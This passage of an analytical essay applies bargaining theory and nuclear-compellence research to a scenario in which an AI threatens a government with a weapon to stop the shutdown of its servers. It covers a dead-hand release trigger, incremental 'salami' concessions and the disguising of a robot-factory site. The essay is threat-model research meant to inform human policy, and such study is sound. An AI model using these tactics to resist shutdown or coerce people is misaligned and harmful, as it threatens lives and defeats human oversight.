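Some invented numbers, which are not Shulman's, show how much depends on those two assumptions. Suppose the AI tells a government to leave its servers alone, and the government must either comply or try to shut them down. Let q be the chance that the AI attacks if the government refuses, D the loss from an attack, and L the loss from a takeover, with losses measured from 0 to 1. If no attack comes, the shutdown works with probability s. If the government yields, the AI takes over with probability t. The average costs are then:

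Refusing: qD + (1 − q)(1 − s)L

Yielding: tL

If D = 0.8, L = 0.9, s = 0.8 and t = 0.6, the expected loss from yielding is 0.54. If the government puts the chance of an attack at 30 per cent, the expected loss from refusing is about 0.37, so it should refuse. At 80 per cent, the loss from refusing rises to about 0.68, so it should yield. The two losses are equal near 58 per cent, but that threshold changes a lot when the other numbers change.

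| Change to the example | Cost of yielding | Yield if the chance of attack is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 58 per cent |
| Takeover more likely after yielding (t = 0.8) | 0.72 | 87 per cent |
| Takeover certain after yielding (t = 1) | 0.90 | Never |
| Takeover less harmful (L = 0.5) | 0.30 | 29 per cent |
| Good defences against the weapon (D = 0.3) | 0.54 | Never |

The third row shows Patel's position. If yielding always ends in a takeover, and a takeover is worse than the attack, the government should refuse even when it is sure the AI will attack. Shulman replies that t and L could be lower, since people might catch up or the AI might treat them well. Good defences also favour refusal, because they make the attack a smaller loss than the risk of a takeover.

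The formula treats yielding as a single act, although the AI could return with further demands. It also assumes that obedience would prevent an attack, that an attack wouldn't also end in a takeover, and that the AI would have time to respond to a sudden shutdown. It includes only one government, but the AI would have to deter every state able to reach its servers, so the least cautious of them might decide the matter for everyone. Leaders might also care more about their own lives or their hold on power than about the losses in the formula.

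### Would the AI carry out the threat?

To raise the government's estimate of q, the AI has to show both that it has the weapon and that it would use it.

A state can prove it has a nuclear bomb by testing it on its own territory, but an AI has nowhere to do that. Patel's harmless agent that turns everybody blue would prove that the AI could make something new and spread it widely, but not that it could make something lethal. Releasing it would also give scientists a sample to study and investigators evidence to trace, and governments would start preparing for the next release. If the AI instead gave experts enough detail to convince them, it would also be helping them work on a defence.

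Suppose the government believes the weapon is real but begins shutting the AI down anyway. If the AI expects to survive, an attack would kill the people who keep its servers running. If it expects to lose, an attack won't save it. Either way, it gains little by attacking at that point, and a government that works this out may refuse to give in. A threat of a smaller attack would be more credible, because it would leave the AI enough workers, but the government would also have less reason to yield. In the example, a loss of 0.3 is not enough to make the government yield.

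The AI might try to give up control over the decision by arranging for the weapon to be released if its servers shut down. For the threat to work, the government would have to believe that the arrangement exists, and an ordinary power cut might set it off. Nuclear strategists have long discussed such threats that leave something to chance. *Standoffs*, a chapter from a 2017 book by the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, argues that leaders rarely make these threats because they prefer to stay in control. An AI facing certain shutdown might be more willing to take the risk because it would have less to lose.

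### Why the two sides might fail to agree

Political scientists often treat war as a failure of bargaining. Fighting destroys some of what the two sides want, so there should be a deal that both prefer to war. If each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the prize, each can expect 40% of the prize from fighting, but would get 50% from an equal split. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein applies this model to AI and finds two reasons to expect such deals to fail.

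One obstacle to a deal is bad information. If each side in that example thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects 0.56 from fighting, and no split can give both of them that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely with AI. Tests of AI ability don't measure the chance of winning a war, and humans and AI have never fought one to learn from. People may also be overconfident because they are used to AI systems that obey them. Both sides have reason to bluff, and a bluff is harder to detect when nobody knows what the AI can do.

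The other is the commitment problem. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) explains how it can cause a war even when both sides know everything about each other. Suppose one side is getting stronger. To keep the peace, it must offer its rival at least as much as the rival could get by fighting now. Part of that offer is a promise about the future, and once the rising side is strong enough, it will gain by breaking that promise. The rival can foresee this, so it may fight while it still has the advantage.

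In the simplest version, with two patient sides, the declining side fights if Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in the other side's chance of winning and d is the share of the prize that fighting destroys. In Shulman's scenario, humanity is the declining side, and fighting means shutting down the servers. If a shutdown would destroy a fifth of everything at stake, humanity should go ahead with it when it expects the AI's chance of winning to rise by more than 25 percentage points. An AI building its own robots could easily gain that much.

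If fighting would destroy more than half of what is at stake, however, the condition can never hold, because no chance can rise by more than 100 percentage points. This supports Shulman's case, since a destructive enough weapon could make a government accept its own decline. But governments have to weight the damage by the chance that the AI would really attack. A weapon that would destroy 80 per cent, with a 30 per cent chance of use, gives an expected loss of 24 per cent. Humans should then act if they expect the AI to gain more than about 32 points. Whether a weapon protects the AI therefore depends partly on how likely governments think the AI is to use it.

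Granting some demands also shifts power to the side that made them. Powell's examples include the Golan Heights, high ground that gives whoever holds it a military advantage. A government may grant such a demand even if it knows that others will follow. Powell reports a result by another political scientist, James Fearon, that explains why. If each concession shifts power only slightly, the rising side can make one demand after another, each set so that its rival does no better by fighting, and the two never go to war. War becomes likely when a single concession shifts power a great deal, as the loss of a mountain pass might.

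An AI could make use of this. In the worked example, the government would lose 0.09 by granting a demand that raised the chance of takeover by 10 percentage points, but at least 0.18 by refusing, even if the AI were certain not to attack. The government would grant that demand, and might grant the next five for the same reason. The equivalent of the mountain pass would be the first site where the AI could make its own chips and robots without people. A government that could identify the site would have good reason to stop conceding there, which gives the AI good reason to disguise it.

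Goldstein adds that an AI's power may jump sharply even without concessions, because new abilities can appear suddenly and AI systems may improve themselves. Bargaining over self-improvement or an off-switch would be particularly hard, since even a compromise would change how powerful the AI was. Goldstein's remedies include measuring AI capabilities better and capping them. Both measures would have to be in place before the AI took over the software controls.

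These problems make a fight more likely, because a government that expects the AI to break its promises has less reason to give in, however frightening the weapon.

### Refusing to work

People could threaten in turn to stop producing what the AI needs. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) models an AI that cares nothing for human welfare, is too strong to punish and has only one chance to take what people have. People first choose how much to produce. If they produce a large surplus, the AI steals it. If they produce only enough to live on, there is little worth stealing, and an AI that wants more has to pay for it in advance.

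The AI will pay if β ≥ I/E, where E is the value of trade to the AI, I is what it gets by ignoring people, and β is how much it values a later payoff compared with the same payoff now. If trade is worth 10 and ignoring people is worth 6, the AI pays if β is at least 0.6. Thompson based the model on a study of how producers in precolonial west central Africa dealt with bandits.

The argument suits an AI that moves early, because it still needs people to supply labour and electricity, and it can't steal work they haven't done yet. But in this part of the model the AI can only trade, steal or leave people alone. It can't threaten to kill them for producing too little, as the AI in Shulman's scenario could. People would also have to hold out together, while the AI might need only a small number of them to give in.

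Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan, but an AI that expects humans to shut it down within weeks has much less reason to wait. Refusing to work would also stop being effective against an AI that no longer needed human goods. Thompson suggests that people might then give it something in return for limiting the harm it does, but they would still need to have something it wanted.

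### What nuclear threats have achieved

The closest historical evidence comes from states with nuclear weapons. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, studied 210 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. In each case, a state demanded a change and threatened force if the target refused. A threat counted as successful if the target complied without the challenger having to use force. The American demand that Iraq leave Kuwait therefore counted as a failure, even though the United States and its allies won the war that followed.

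*The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* (Perkovich, 2017), a review of Sechser and Fuhrmann's later book, reports that threats by states with nuclear weapons succeeded 20 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for other states. When only the state making the threat had nuclear weapons, the rate was 16 per cent. The nuclear states' count of ten successes is inflated, because the United States, Britain and France are each credited with making Serbia withdraw heavy artillery from Sarajevo, which was a single event.

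Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that compellent threats work best when the challenger could seize what it is demanding and would suffer little for carrying out the threat. Nuclear weapons meet neither condition well. They can destroy a city but can't capture it intact, and a state that used them to get its way would face sanctions, isolation and new enemies.

Matthew Kroenig, Miriam Krieger and Hans Noel reanalysed the same data in Good Authority's *Why nuclear superiority matters for compellence* (2014). They found that since 1945 nuclear states had succeeded in 10 of 49 attempts (about 20 per cent) and other states in 16 of 69 (about 23 per cent). Most of the gap in the original figures therefore comes from threats made before nuclear weapons existed. They also found that nuclear states make such threats about once in every 1,000 opportunities, compared with once in 16,000 for other states,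 and so succeed more often per opportunity. No nuclear state had tried to compel another with a larger arsenal.

States with nuclear weapons made more threats, which is a good reason to think that the weapons make states bolder. However, these states also tend to have large armies and interests all over the world, which would lead them to make more threats anyway. There is weaker reason to think that nuclear weapons make targets give in, because each threat was no more likely to work than one from a state without them. For a government that has already received an AI's demand, the success rate per threat is more useful than the number of threats.

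In *Compelling with the Bomb?*, Downes and Glaser raise the more basic objection that most of these cases involved no nuclear threat. They checked 50 compellent threats by nuclear states and found no sign of a nuclear threat in 44. Their 2024 working paper counts only ten real nuclear compellent threats since 1945, three of which plausibly succeeded. With so few cases, judging one outcome differently would change the success rate by ten percentage points.

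All three successes are also open to dispute. Japan surrendered in 1945 after two atomic bombs, but the Soviet Union also invaded Manchuria that week. The Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba in 1962, but the United States promised not to invade the island and privately agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey. China agreed to border talks after a Soviet threat in 1969, but conceded nothing in them.

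Downes and Glaser's explanation fits the AI case better than the averages do. They argue that in most crises, a state that fears its opponent's weapons can back down early, so the states that remain are unusually determined. A surprise threat is more likely to succeed because the target hasn't had the chance to back down. They class four of the ten threats as surprises, though Cuba only partly fits. Two of those four succeeded, compared with one of the other six. A government that learned of an AI's weapon from the AI itself would be surprised.

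Surprise isn't enough to make a government give in to a threat. During the Suez crisis of 1956, the Soviet Union suddenly threatened Britain and France with rocket attacks. It had little at stake and couldn't reach either country with nuclear weapons, and both treated the threat as a bluff. In 1945, Japan had seen an atomic bomb destroy a city and had no way to retaliate, yet its cabinet stayed divided over surrender until the emperor intervened. An AI that had demonstrated only a harmless biological or chemical agent, and whose servers governments could hit with missiles, would be in a much weaker position than the United States was then.

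### How an AI differs from a nuclear state

The historical record is evidence that governments would refuse an AI that demanded land, factories or surrender. It is much weaker evidence that they would defy a threat meant to stop them from destroying the AI's servers. Such a threat is deterrence, and Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that nuclear weapons may work for that purpose.

Governments might not see the demand as deterrence, though. The AI would have taken the servers from their owners, so people would see a shutdown as taking back their own property. Perkovich reports that Sechser and Fuhrmann argue defenders are usually more determined than challengers, because people care more about keeping what they have than about gaining something new. In a dispute over the servers, both sides could see themselves as defenders. Sechser and Fuhrmann also tested whether states use nuclear weapons to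 protect what they have just seized. They found little evidence that states do, though they thought Russia's actions in Ukraine might be an exception.

The two conditions for compellence give a mixed answer for an AI. It wouldn't need to seize its servers, since it would already control them. If it wanted a factory and the people who run it, a biological weapon could kill the workers but wouldn't give the AI a way to replace them. The political consequences of an attack would matter less to the AI than to a state, because an AI that humans are about to shut down has little to lose from sanctions and isolation. Its survival would also be at stake, which *Standoffs* argues is rarely true of states that make compellent threats. But an attack would kill people the AI depends on, a problem nuclear states usually don't have.

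A mass-casualty attack would hurt the AI itself while it still depends on people for physical work. Robots that could replace those people would remove this deterrent and might also let the AI take factories by force. A government that intends to refuse the AI's demands should therefore do so before the AI has such robots, when an attack would hurt the AI most and a shutdown is most likely to work. But the early demands are also the smallest, and so the easiest to grant.
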